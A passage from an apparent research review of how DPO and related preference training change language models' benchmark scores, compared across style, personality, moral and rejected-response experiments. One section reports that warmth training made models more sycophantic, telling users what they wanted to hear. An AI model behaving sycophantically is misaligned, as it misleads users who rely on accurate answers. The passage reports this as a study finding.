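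The chosen and rejected answers in this experiment differed in more than style. In most pairs, the rejected answer was shorter (about 90 words against 200) and lacked the chosen answer's numbers and dates, so the model could have learned to prefer length, specific facts or both. The remaining pairs contrasted a correct tool call with one that named the wrong tool, which isn't a difference in style. Yuan didn't train on either type of pair alone.

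The losses may also have had little to do with style. DPO may have partly undone skills the model had recently learned in SFT, while leaving most of what it learned in pretraining intact. SFT had taught the model the required formats for writing tool calls and choosing labels, but had included nothing in the extraction format, and extraction was the only one of the three tasks that didn't get worse after DPO. The preference data also included tool calls, which could have kept the loss on that task small. With only three tasks, this explanation is a conjecture, as is Yuan's suggestion that the short labels suffered because they were least like the long chosen answers. Extraction may also have held up because at least 81 of its 160 questions concerned the same company and section of a filing as some preference pair.

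After only 20 training steps on a total of 160 preference pairs, accuracy on the labelling task had already fallen by 8.6 points. Yuan used a constant learning rate with no warmup, which may have contributed to the early drop.

### Training against repetition

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, report a large loss from DPO meant to reduce repetition in a model's writing. They had converted Qwen3.8-27B into a model that reads and writes one byte at a time. It did about as well as the original on most tests, but 46% of its answers contained repeated sequences. They then ran DPO on pairs of the model's own responses. In each pair, the chosen response had little repetition and passed an automatic style check, while the rejected one repeated itself or ran to the length limit.

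After DPO on 4,460 pairs, the share of bad responses fell from 11.9% to 7.7%. On 300 GSM8K problems, accuracy dropped from 97.7% to 80.7%, a net loss of 51 problems. The drop is far larger than sampling error could explain, but it comes from a single run. It occurred despite two common precautions: the model had written both responses in every pair, and the objective included a term to keep the chosen responses likely.

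The model's average output on GSM8K problems tripled, from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens, even though the rejected response was longer in 99% of the pairs. The median rejected response was 4,918 bytes long, and the median chosen response was 634. Zhang and colleagues averaged log-probabilities over length, which removes the direct reward for being short but doesn't explain why the answers became so much longer. On some of the problems it no longer solved, the model may have run on without reaching a result. The published accuracy doesn't separate these cases from arithmetic mistakes, and GSM8K requires very little factual knowledge in any case.

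In a second attempt, they ran SFT on the best of the model's own responses, then DPO on 7,004 pairs. GSM8K accuracy was 92.7%, much better than after DPO alone but still five points below the starting score. A third round brought bad responses down to 0.2%, but the model had almost stopped reasoning. Of the 252 answers that included a reasoning section, 211 had one shorter than 60 characters.

Zhang and colleagues traced this to how they had selected the pairs. They had often used the shortest acceptable response as the chosen one, which favoured responses with hardly any reasoning. They later required the chosen response to contain at least a quarter as much reasoning as the rejected one, and matched the total lengths as closely as they could. So a preference for concise writing can train a model to skip steps it needs, even if every chosen response is correct.

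### Changes of tone and values without a loss on MMLU

In other experiments, DPO substantially changed a model's behaviour but barely affected its exam scores. Çalık and Akkus (2025), in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, trained three models to sound more like people. They had Llama 3 70B answer about 10,900 questions twice, once conversationally and once formally, and used the conversational answer as the chosen response. In blind comparisons, participants judged the tuned model more human-like than the original 80 to 90% of the time. Some pairs also differed in content. In one, the chosen answer passes on advice from the speaker's grandmother, while the rejected answer explains that a language model has no personal experiences.

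Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025), in *HISTOIRESMORALES*, used 8,400 pairs from short stories in French or English. Both responses continued the same story, one with a moral action and the other with an immoral one of nearly the same length. They trained some models to prefer the moral action and others to prefer the immoral one. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, trained on preferences for helpful or harmless answers, with five seeds per experiment. These pairs differ in content as well as style, but like the style pairs they were not designed to teach exam subjects. The scores before and after DPO were:

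| Chosen over rejected | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational over formal | Llama 3 8B Instruct | MMLU-Pro | 29.6 | 30.0 |
| Conversational over formal | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | MMLU-Pro | 36.5 | 37.8 |
| Conversational over formal | Mistral Nemo Instruct | MMLU-Pro | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| Moral over immoral, French | Mistral 7B | MMLU, no examples | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| Immoral over moral, French | Mistral 7B | MMLU, no examples | 58.7 | 59.2 |
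| Moral over immoral, English | Mistral 7B | MMLU, no examples | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| Immoral over moral, English | Mistral 7B | MMLU, no examples | 58.7 | 58.1 |
| More helpful answer | Mistral 7B | MMLU | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| More harmless answer | Mistral 7B | MMLU | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| More helpful answer | Mistral 7B Instruct | MMLU | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| More harmless answer | Mistral 7B Instruct | MMLU | 53.5 | 52.9 |

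The MMLU-Pro scores are lower than those quoted elsewhere because the leaderboard rescales them so that random guessing scores zero. None of the changes in the table is clearly larger than sampling error. The results don't rule out losses of up to about a point, but they would have shown a loss of four or five points, like Gemma's.

Conversational training still lowered scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about things like length and format. Llama lost 9.1 points, Qwen 3.0 and Mistral Nemo 9.3. Thakkar and colleagues found more serious damage in the pretrained Mistral 7B. After DPO for helpfulness, the harmlessness score of its responses to difficult prompts fell from 1.3 to −9.4, and they describe the model as having degenerated. Yet its MMLU score rose by 0.4 points. Gemma's worst writing also came from the DPO run with the smallest MMLU loss, so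 a steady MMLU score is weak evidence that a model can still write well.

Thakkar and colleagues' results also depend on the dataset. The table uses BeaverTails, in which the harmless answers are usually informative. They report that DPO degraded performance significantly when they trained for harmlessness on HH-RLHF, an older dataset in which many preferred answers simply decline to help. On BeaverTails, SFT lowered MMLU scores by up to 1.7 points and DPO by at most 0.6. But they ran SFT with a learning rate four times as high and a larger LoRA correction, so the comparison doesn't establish that DPO itself lowers scores less.

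Less detailed evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small models, including Gemma 3 4B, eleven personalities, such as sarcastic, poetic and over-apologetic. The chosen responses came from a larger model playing the character, and the rejected ones were the usual answers of the model being trained. They report little to no effect on common benchmarks. But they added a KL penalty to DPO, along with a term that kept the chosen responses likely, and then used SFT on the model's descriptions of its own character and its conversations with itself. The result is therefore evidence about the whole procedure more than about plain DPO.

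*HumT DumT* (2025) used DPO to make a model sound less human, and the tuned model scored higher on RewardBench. That benchmark tests how well a model ranks better responses above worse ones, so the higher score doesn't show whether the tuning affected the model's knowledge.

### Personality training and the effect of the prompt

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found an apparent exception in *BIG5-CHAT*. They trained Llama 3 70B on dialogue replies that expressed a high or low level of one of five personality traits. In DPO, the rejected response was a reply in the same dialogue with the opposite level of the trait. Without training or an assigned personality, the model averaged 54.0% across MMLU and GPQA. The table compares this average with the scores under an assigned personality.

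| Personality | Prompt only | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| High conscientiousness | 36.2 | 53.7 | 43.0 |
| Low conscientiousness | 42.6 | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| High agreeableness | 50.7 | 53.1 | 34.9 |
| High neuroticism | 43.6 | 53.5 | 32.9 |
| Low extraversion | 52.5 | 53.9 | 54.1 |
| Average of all ten | 47.5 | 52.9 | 43.3 |

For several personalities, scores were around 20 points lower after DPO, but Li and colleagues also told the trained models at test time which personality to adopt. Prompting alone lowered the original model's score by almost 18 points when it was told to be conscientious. Its weights hadn't changed, so it can't have lost the knowledge. It may have answered in character, or in a form that the scorer didn't recognise. Li and colleagues don't report how the DPO models scored without a personality in the prompt, which would isolate the effect of training.

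The SFT models also had a personality in their prompts, but their scores stayed within three points of the original. This suggests that DPO made the assigned personality interfere with answering exam questions more than SFT did. Li and colleagues conclude that training on their dialogues does not impair the ability to answer questions. That fits their SFT results on these two tests but not most of their DPO results.

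### Warmth training without rejected responses

SFT intended to change a model's tone can also make the model less reliable. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used responses rewritten to sound caring and informal. The rewriting instructions were to preserve every factual detail, add little length and introduce no new formatting, so the responses were meant to differ from the originals almost only in tone. The warmer models were still less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

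Style training can make answers worse even with SFT, which doesn't train against rejected responses, so training against them can't be the only cause. This harm may not appear on MMLU, because a model can pick the right option in an exam and still agree with a distressed user who has the same fact wrong.

### Why the results differ

Who wrote the training responses doesn't predict which experiments lowered scores. Gemma and the byte-level Qwen model trained on their own outputs (on-policy data), and both lost points. Çalık and Akkus used answers from another model, and Leteno and colleagues used stories by people and their translations, yet neither found a loss on the exam. On-policy data may still be safer, other things being equal, but it did not prevent the losses in Gemma and Qwen.

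The size of the weight update doesn't explain the results any better. The Gemma runs used LoRA with a rank of 256 and included the output layer, which affects every prediction, while Çalık and Akkus used a rank of 8 to protect the model's other abilities. But Yuan also used a rank of 8, changed 0.034% of the parameters and saw accuracy on one task fall by 30 points. And when Paech and colleagues trained only the output layer of Llama 3.3 70B with FTPO, its MMLU score hardly changed.

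A more promising explanation is that the drop in scores depends on how strongly the training opposes something the model does often. To stop using its most frequent words, Gemma had to change its most likely choice at thousands of positions, and the byte-level Qwen model had to stop repeating itself, which it did in nearly half its answers. But the conversational training also changed the models' usual manner enough for most people to notice, and it didn't lower their MMLU-Pro scores. These experiments differ in model, data, loss and test, so comparing them can't identify the cause.

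## Experiments that vary the rejected responses

It is easier to tell why an MMLU score fell if an experiment changes only one response in each pair and keeps the other response, the model and the prompts fixed. Several groups have run tests close to this, mostly on general preference data. In some of them, worse rejected responses led to higher MMLU scores, and SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered them more than DPO did.

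### Changing one response at a time

Pan and colleagues, who derived the distribution that minimises the DPO loss, also ran DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected five responses from various models and ranked them with a reward model. They varied which ranks served as the chosen and rejected responses. The checkpoint scored 62.1% on 5-shot MMLU before DPO. The scores below are averages over three runs, and the quality gap is the difference between the average reward-model scores of the chosen and rejected responses.

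| Chosen | Rejected | Quality gap | MMLU after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 7.61 | 64.8 |
| Best | Low | 3.97 | 63.4 |
| Best | Medium | 3.25 | 63.3 |
| Best | High | 2.29 | 62.5 |
| High | Worst | 5.32 | 63.7 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.36 | 62.1 |
| Low | Worst | 3.64 | 61.4 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines how well DPO works, while the quality of the rejected ones has no consistent effect. This fits their five benchmarks taken together, but on MMLU the score fell each time the rejected responses improved, by 2.3 points in all. Moving the chosen responses from the low rank to the best had a larger effect, raising the score by 3.4 points. Per unit of reward-model score, improving the chosen responses changed MMLU about twice as much as worsening the rejected ones. Only one of the seven combinations ended below the starting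 score, and its 0.7-point loss could be sampling error.

They repeated the experiment on 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers. When the chosen responses were the best-ranked ones, MMLU was between 62.6% and 62.8% regardless of which responses were rejected. When the rejected responses were the worst-ranked ones, chosen responses of any rank below the best gave 61.2% or 61.3%, a loss of almost a point. The effect of the rejected responses on UltraFeedback may therefore not carry over to other data. Alternatively, it may need more training to appear, since the Open Assistant runs were only a ninth as long.

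Pan and colleagues also kept the chosen responses identical and changed the quality gap by swapping the rejected ones. MMLU rose from 64.7% to 64.9% when the gap widened from 1.92 to 3.54, and from 64.0% to 64.2% when it widened from 1.34 to 4.51. When they instead held the gap at about 3.5 and improved the chosen responses, MMLU rose from 61.9% to 64.9%. These results support their conclusion more strongly than the ranking experiment does.

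But reward-model scores don't fully explain the MMLU results. One dataset in this test had chosen responses with an average score of −2.98 and a gap of 3.54, and led to 64.9% on MMLU. In the ranking experiment, the chosen responses scored higher (−0.93) and the gap was slightly wider, but MMLU was only 63.4%. The ranking experiment drew on responses from more models, so the source of the text may affect MMLU by a point or more even when a reward model rates it highly.

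### Rejected responses from the model itself

Pan and colleagues also tested on-policy rejected responses. They kept the best-ranked responses as chosen and had the model write the rejected ones as training went on. For comparison, they ran SFT on the same chosen responses, with no rejected ones at all. The MMLU scores, from the same starting point of 62.1%, were:

| Prompts | SFT on the chosen responses | DPO, model's own responses rejected | DPO, worst-ranked responses rejected |
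|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 60.4 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.6 | 62.0 | 64.8 |

On Open Assistant, SFT lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and on-policy DPO lowered it by 1.5. A model can therefore lose MMLU points by training on the chosen text alone, so a drop after DPO is not by itself evidence that the rejected responses caused it.

The similarity between SFT and on-policy DPO has a mathematical explanation. At the start of training the weight σ(−βm) is one half for every pair, so the rejected responses contribute an average of ∇ log π_θ(y | x) over whatever the model writes. That average is always zero:

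$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\,1=0$$

Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Pushing A down by one step of size 1 lowers its logit by 0.3, and pushing B down by the same step raises A's logit by 0.7. The model writes A more often, so A is also rejected more often, and the average change in its logit is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. This leaves the push towards the chosen responses, as in SFT, and a weak pull towards the reference model. The result is approximate, because the weights drift apart during training. It also requires fresh responses at every stage, so it does not apply to a fixed set of responses that the model wrote before training.

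With the same chosen text, rejecting the worst-ranked responses gave MMLU scores 2.2 and 2.8 points higher than rejecting the model's own responses. Under the squeezing argument, the opposite should happen, because rejecting text the model is unlikely to write should do more harm. But the worst-ranked responses came from elsewhere and were also selected for being bad, so the comparison can't separate the effect of source from the effect of quality.

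Adding a few on-policy responses to an existing dataset had almost no effect on MMLU. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, Pan and colleagues sampled eight responses from the SFT checkpoint and kept the best. This response became the chosen response if it beat the existing chosen one, and the rejected response otherwise. The MMLU score stayed within 0.2 points of the score without on-policy data, while the AlpacaEval score rose by almost five points when the existing chosen responses were good.

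### Learning from two weaker models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model can improve by training on chosen responses from weaker models if the rejected responses are weaker still. If only the chosen responses mattered, this training should make the model worse. Their experiment used the same Tülu 3 checkpoint as Pan and colleagues. A small model wrote every chosen response, the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one, and nobody checked which was better.

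| Chosen over rejected | MMLU of the model that wrote the chosen responses | MMLU after DPO | PopQA after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 66.1 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.7 | 67.4 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 62.9 | 68.8 | 30.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 69.5 | 69.4 | 31.7 |
| Tülu 3's own preference data | – | 69.8 | 30.3 |

The starting score is 66.1% here and 62.1% in Pan and colleagues' experiments, although the weights are the same. The two groups must have tested the model differently, so only the changes within each study are comparable.

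The pairs from Llama 3B and Qwen 1.5B are the most informative because those models score three and six points lower on MMLU than the checkpoint, yet the checkpoint gained 2.7 and 1.3 points from being trained to prefer their answers. The Qwen 3B pairs gave the largest gain of the three, but that model was weaker than the checkpoint only on other tests and already scored higher on MMLU. Gains on PopQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, were much smaller than on the MATH test, where scores rose by nine to eleven points. The MMLU gains therefore more likely came from better reasoning or better use of existing knowledge than from new facts.

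Geng and colleagues also compared DPO with SFT on the same weak text. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, then trained two Llama models on what remained:

| Model | MMLU before | SFT on the chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 62.9 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 71.8 | 65.7 | 72.0 |

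SFT lowered the larger model's MMLU score by six points, while DPO did not lower it. Adding rejected responses thus went with a higher score here, though one would expect a lower score if reducing the probability of rejected text were the main cause of the alignment tax. DPO's advantage on MMLU disappeared when the chosen responses were on-policy. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.2% after SFT on its own answers and 72.0% after DPO with those answers as chosen responses and Llama 3.2 3B's answers as rejected ones.

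DPO can change a model's behavior substantially even when the chosen and rejected responses differ only slightly, and in style rather than quality. Geng and colleagues counted the bold section headings in Llama 3.2 3B's answers and found an average of 5.9. After SFT on answers with three headings, the average was 4.4. After DPO that preferred three headings to two, it was 81.1, with almost every word made a heading. Reversing the preference brought the average down to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in each response left it at 6.1. They did not run MMLU on these models, but the experiment is a warning for anyone who makes style pairs, because the model learned to add headings and went far past any example in the data.

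Geng and colleagues paired the seven Qwen 2.5 models in all 21 possible ways, always using the larger model's answers as the chosen responses. The average score on 11 tests rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training lowered the average when the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. In both cases, the chosen and rejected responses became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this reduced good behaviour because both responses were much better than the checkpoint's own. They give no separate MMLU scores for these runs.

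### Why the difference can be enough

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier that sorts points according to which side of a plane they fall on. A direction in space defines each classifier, and its accuracy depends only on the cosine of the angle between that direction and the true one. Let a₀ be the cosine for the student, and a_c and a_r those for the two teachers that supply the chosen and rejected labels. Training helps if

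$$(a_c-a_r)(1-a_0^2)\;>\;a_0\,\langle e_0,\,e_\Delta\rangle$$

where e₀ is the part of the student's direction that is perpendicular to the truth, and e_Δ is the same part of the difference between the teachers. The left side is the useful signal and the right side measures how far the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own. The proof also requires enough dimensions and the right amount of training, because a student that trains for too long picks up the teachers' errors.

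For example, a student with a cosine of 0.8 is right 80% of the time, and teachers with cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 are right 60% and 53% of the time. The signal in this case is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. If all the errors point in unrelated directions, the typical size of the right side is about 0.66/√d in d dimensions. That is 0.066 in 100 dimensions, nearly as large as the signal, but only 0.010 in 4,096 dimensions. Two poor teachers can therefore improve a much better student if one teacher is reliably better than the other.

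When both responses are equally accurate, a_c equals a_r and the signal is zero. Only the error term remains, and it is small and as likely to help as to harm. If language models behaved like this classifier, training on pairs that differ only in style would barely change MMLU scores. Paech and colleagues measured a loss of several points in Gemma, which is too large for this simple analysis to explain.

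### Whether the two findings conflict

Both groups' measurements can be right. Geng and colleagues also found that the quality of the chosen responses matters when they are much worse than the model's own. The pairs from Qwen 1.5B helped least, and once the chosen responses were about as good as the model's, further improvement added little. Many UltraFeedback responses come from older models, so most of the chosen responses Pan and colleagues used may have been weak enough that better ones still helped.

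The checkpoint that learned from Llama 3B's answers scored almost six points above Llama 3B on MMLU, which contradicts Pan and colleagues' description of the chosen responses as a "knowledge ceiling". A ceiling makes sense when the rejected responses are on-policy, because DPO then amounts to imitating the chosen ones. When the rejected responses come from a weaker source, the model learns from the contrast and can outperform both sources. Pan and colleagues' formula allows for this, since it depends on the ratio between the chosen and rejected distributions, not on the chosen one alone.

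### The reference margin and length

Kim and colleagues looked for properties of individual pairs that predict the alignment tax. Their method, BALIGN, gives each pair a risk score before training and keeps only the pairs with the lowest scores. One part of the score uses the reference margin, which compares how likely the untrained model finds the two responses per token:

$$\Delta p_{\text{ref}}=\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

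Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response. Kim and colleagues treat large margins in either direction as risky. If the margin is strongly positive, the model already prefers the chosen response, and training changes the weights without teaching it much. If the margin is strongly negative, training has to overturn a firm preference. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight, whatever its margin. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the risk score is 0.75 times a positive margin or 0.25 times the size of a negative one. A pair with average log-probabilities of −1.0 for the chosen response and −1.4 for the rejected one scores 0.30, and the reverse pair scores 0.10.

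The length score is half the difference in tokens between the two responses, whichever is longer. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the penalty for a longer chosen response was three times the penalty for a longer rejected one. These settings came from a search for the best results, and they do not support the prediction from Razin and colleagues' theory that a preference for shorter responses is more disruptive than a preference for longer ones.

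Kim and colleagues tested the scores on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They ranked the data by each score, split it into fifths, and trained Llama separately on each fifth. The loss below is in points, averaged over MMLU and four tests of instruction following, science questions, programming and arithmetic.

| Fifth of the data | Loss, sorted by reference margin | Loss, sorted by length difference |
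|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Third | 0.52 | 1.77 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 1.35 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 | 2.19 |

Every fifth has the same number of pairs, so the amount of data does not explain the trend. The damage from extreme reference margins is concentrated in the last fifth, and the model also learned only about half as much about the preferences from that fifth as from the others. A developer could therefore drop the pairs with the most extreme margins and lose very little. The model learned as much from pairs with large differences in length as from pairs with small ones, but the pairs with large differences did more damage.

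Kim and colleagues don't report MMLU separately for the fifths, and the average may hide what happened to it. When they trained Llama on all the helpfulness pairs, its instruction-following score fell by 9.9 points and its arithmetic score by 8.6, but MMLU fell by 2.6. They do report MMLU for the complete method, which adds a third score for overlap in vocabulary with benchmark text and keeps 5% of the pairs:

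| Training data | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.78 | 68.78 | 73.49 | 73.49 |
| All pairs | 66.22 | 65.66 | 73.02 | 73.00 |
| Random 5% | 68.22 | 67.72 | 73.37 | 73.16 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 68.46 | 67.97 | 72.89 | 73.05 |

Llama's losses of 2.6 and 3.1 points on the full data are among the clearest drops in MMLU after DPO. Kim and colleagues scored multiple-choice tests from probabilities, so the drops can't come from a program failing to find the answer in a long reply. Their learning rate was ten times Pan and colleagues', which may have contributed to the drops. Qwen lost only half a point on the same pairs at the same learning rate, so the data alone do not determine the loss.

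The table provides little evidence about whether BALIGN selects better pairs for MMLU. Training on all the pairs took about 1,000 steps and training on 5% took about 50, so much of the difference between those rows probably comes from training less. Compared with a random 5%, BALIGN scored a quarter of a point higher on Llama and slightly lower on Qwen, and these differences are within sampling error. For Llama on helpfulness, BALIGN's five-test average is 1.2 points higher than random selection's, and nine programming problems account for almost all of that difference.

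### Pairs that are too difficult

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, blame pairs that are too difficult for the model. They split the preference data in half at random, ran DPO on one half and computed the loss on the other, then swapped the halves and repeated the process with new splits. They treated pairs with a high average loss as difficult, because a model trained on similar data still ranks them wrongly or only barely correctly. These pairs were largely the same for models trained on different subsets.

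Gao and colleagues then ran DPO on only the easier half of an UltraFeedback dataset. For Mistral 7B, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9%. The 5-shot MMLU scores were:

| Model | SFT | DPO on all pairs | DPO on the easier half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.77 | 57.38 | 59.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.86 | 74.06 | 74.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.79 | 63.47 | 63.99 |
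| Gemma 2 9B | 70.82 | 71.17 | 70.88 |

Ordinary DPO lowered Mistral's MMLU score by 2.4 points, and training on only the easier half of the pairs avoided most of that loss. The other models lost almost nothing under ordinary DPO. The cause of Mistral's improvement is uncertain, because using half the pairs also halves the training, and Gao and colleagues report no MMLU score for a random half. The easier half was worse for arithmetic. Mistral's GSM8K score was 40.7% after SFT, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after DPO on the easier half. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to the loss of mathematical examples and partly to format, since the model often gave the right number in a conversational sentence that the scorer rejected.

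They argue that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. A comparison of model sizes supports this, as the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. They also reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset. This did not help, so they concluded that labelling mistakes were not the main problem. The test is weak because reversing so many labels would also spoil the correct ones.

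Their examples also suggest a stylistic explanation. In the three easiest pairs of the smaller dataset, the rejected response is in excited baby talk, with stage directions such as "giggle" and "bounce bounce". In one of the three hardest pairs, the chosen response is in this gushing style and the rejected one is a plain "Yes." A model that has learned from most of the data to avoid this style will rank such a pair wrongly, however capable it is. Some pairs may therefore be difficult because they contradict the style preference in the rest of the data.

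Training on easy pairs can also lower MMLU scores. When Kim and colleagues tested Gao and colleagues' method by keeping the easiest 5% of the harmlessness pairs, Llama's MMLU score fell to 64.86%, lower than after training on all the pairs. BALIGN's selection of the same size taught the preference slightly better and left MMLU at 67.97%. This three-point gap is the best evidence in this comparison that MMLU depends on which pairs are chosen, not just how many.

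### Random wrong answers

Multiple-choice exams offer a cheap source of preference pairs, with the correct option as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected response. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, made such pairs from MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, and picked the wrong option at random. The models had to write the answer instead of choosing a letter. Accuracy on unseen MedQA questions, in per cent, was:

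| Model | Untrained | SFT on correct answers | DPO with random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 56.0 | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.5 | 77.5 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.5 | 57.0 | 64.0 |

DPO did worse than SFT for the two models that had more medical knowledge at the start and better for the one that had the least. Tanna and Jindal attribute this to random wrong options being too easy to reject. A model that can already identify the answer as a heart drug learns little from rejecting an antibiotic, whereas a weaker model may still learn something. The training loss fell almost to zero after about 400 steps for Phi-3 and Qwen, which fits this account. But Tanna and Jindal did not try more plausible wrong answers, so the explanation is untested.

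The figures should also be read with caution. Tanna and Jindal describe accuracy as an exact match with the correct answer, but their average word overlap for the same responses is below 21%, which would be impossible if more than half of them matched exactly. The scorer probably accepted any response that contained the answer. They also report using 500 test questions, but a single run could not score 77.5% on 500 questions, because that would mean 387.5 correct answers. It could on 200. With 200 questions, only Qwen's gap between SFT and DPO is clearly larger than sampling error. The experiment did not include MMLU. All the DPO scores are above those of the untrained models, so the results are evidence of a missed gain in medical knowledge more than of a loss.

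### Results by type of rejected response

These experiments rarely change only one property of the rejected response. A worse response often also comes from a smaller model, has a different length and is less likely under the model being trained. The table groups the results by the property each comparison was mainly about and includes the most important complication for each comparison.

| Property | Comparison | Result | Complication |
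|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Worst against high-ranked responses, with the best as chosen (Pan and colleagues) | MMLU 64.8 against 62.5 on UltraFeedback, no difference on Open Assistant | The quality gap changes too |
| Quality | Random wrong answers against SFT alone (Tanna and Jindal) | Medical accuracy lower for two models, higher for one | One DPO run per model, no MMLU |
| Source | Model's own responses against the worst-ranked from other models (Pan and colleagues) | MMLU 60.6 against 62.8, and 62.0 against 64.8 | Quality differs as well as source |
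| Source | Responses from a model weaker than the one that wrote the chosen ones (Geng and colleagues) | MMLU up by 1.3 to 3.3 points | No run with the same chosen responses and another source |
| Likelihood | Extreme against small reference margins (Kim and colleagues) | Average loss on five tests 3.48 against 0.08 points | Depends on both responses, MMLU not separate |
| Likelihood | All pairs against those that trained models rank correctly most easily (Gao and colleagues) | Mistral's MMLU 57.4 against 59.3, other models almost unchanged | Half as much training |
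| Length | Large against small differences in length (Kim and colleagues) | Average loss on five tests 2.19 against 0.38 points | Longer and shorter rejected responses combined |

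## Rejected responses that are correct but in the wrong style

A rejected response may contain one false sentence among several true ones, or it may be entirely true and lose only for its style. In both cases DPO lowers the probability of all its tokens, including those that state a correct fact. Raising the probability of the chosen response largely cancels this decrease when both responses state the fact in the same words. But if the chosen response words the fact differently, the model can become less likely to state it in its own usual wording, which is also the wording it tends to use on a test.

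Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, measured this effect while training Llama 3.1 8B to be more factual. The model wrote several answers to each of about 8,000 questions, and an automatic checker marked every sentence as true or false. The answer with the largest share of true sentences became the chosen response, and the one with the smallest share became the rejected response. Gu and colleagues then compared ordinary DPO with a version that ignores the true sentences in rejected responses and the false ones in chosen responses. On 177 new questions, the models wrote:

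| Training | True sentences | False sentences | Share true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.2 |
| DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4 |
| DPO ignoring the mismatched sentences | 548 | 161 | 77.5 |

Ordinary DPO removed more than half of the false sentences but also slightly reduced the number of true ones. The modified version increased the number of true sentences by almost a fifth. Gu and colleagues didn't test the two modifications separately, so some of the improvement may come from no longer reinforcing false sentences. The checker that scored these answers had also labelled the training data, but a second scoring method ranked the three models in the same order.

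### Rejecting a model's own correct answers

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara examine a more extreme case, in which most of the rejected responses are correct. They first taught Llama 3 8B Instruct the contents of 265 articles and stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, by continuing its pretraining on synthetic text about them. Without access to the originals, the model then answered 56.2% of 4,609 four-option questions correctly, up from 41.2%. To improve it further, they ran DPO on 52,582 pairs about the same texts. GPT-5 mini wrote the chosen responses with access to the source material, and the rejected responses were the Llama model's own answers.

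This recipe assumes that the model's own answer is usually wrong. That was true in an earlier paper from the same team, *PASTA* (2026), which taught a model recent news. After one round of training, the model's accuracy was 0.54 with a DPO stage and 0.25 without one.

On QuALITY, however, 67% of the rejected responses were factually correct. One question asks how Charlie, the last man on Earth, reacts to the Chrysler Building. The chosen and rejected responses both pick option C and give similar reasons, but the rejected one is 40 words longer and repeats the option's text after the letter. DPO still trains the model away from the rejected response, even though it gives the same answer.

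The 67% figure depends on how strictly the judge, GPT-5 mini, compares answers. It rated each rejected response from 0 to 1, and Yamamoto and Kawahara treated a pair as style-only if the rating was at least 0.5. But the judge's instructions define 0.3 to 0.6 as partial overlap with significant factual differences, so some of these pairs differ in more than style. When the judge saw only the question and the two responses, without the source article, it rated 89% of the rejected responses as correct, though no person checked its ratings in either case.

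The second dataset, AToKE, tests facts that change over time. For example, the footballer Brian Kidd played for Manchester United until 1974 and then for Arsenal. The model has to name the right club for the period in the question. Yamamoto and Kawahara taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 8,819 such cases before running DPO. This time, the two responses differed only in style in 85% of the pairs.

Ordinary DPO lowered accuracy on both tests. With the learning rate from the original DPO paper, accuracy on QuALITY fell from 56.2% to 52.8% at the best checkpoint and to 47.0% at the last. Accuracy on AToKE fell from 88.5% to 73.8%. Almost all of that loss was on the newer fact in each case, where accuracy fell from 89.2% to 62.0%. Accuracy on the older facts fell from 87.8% to 85.5%.

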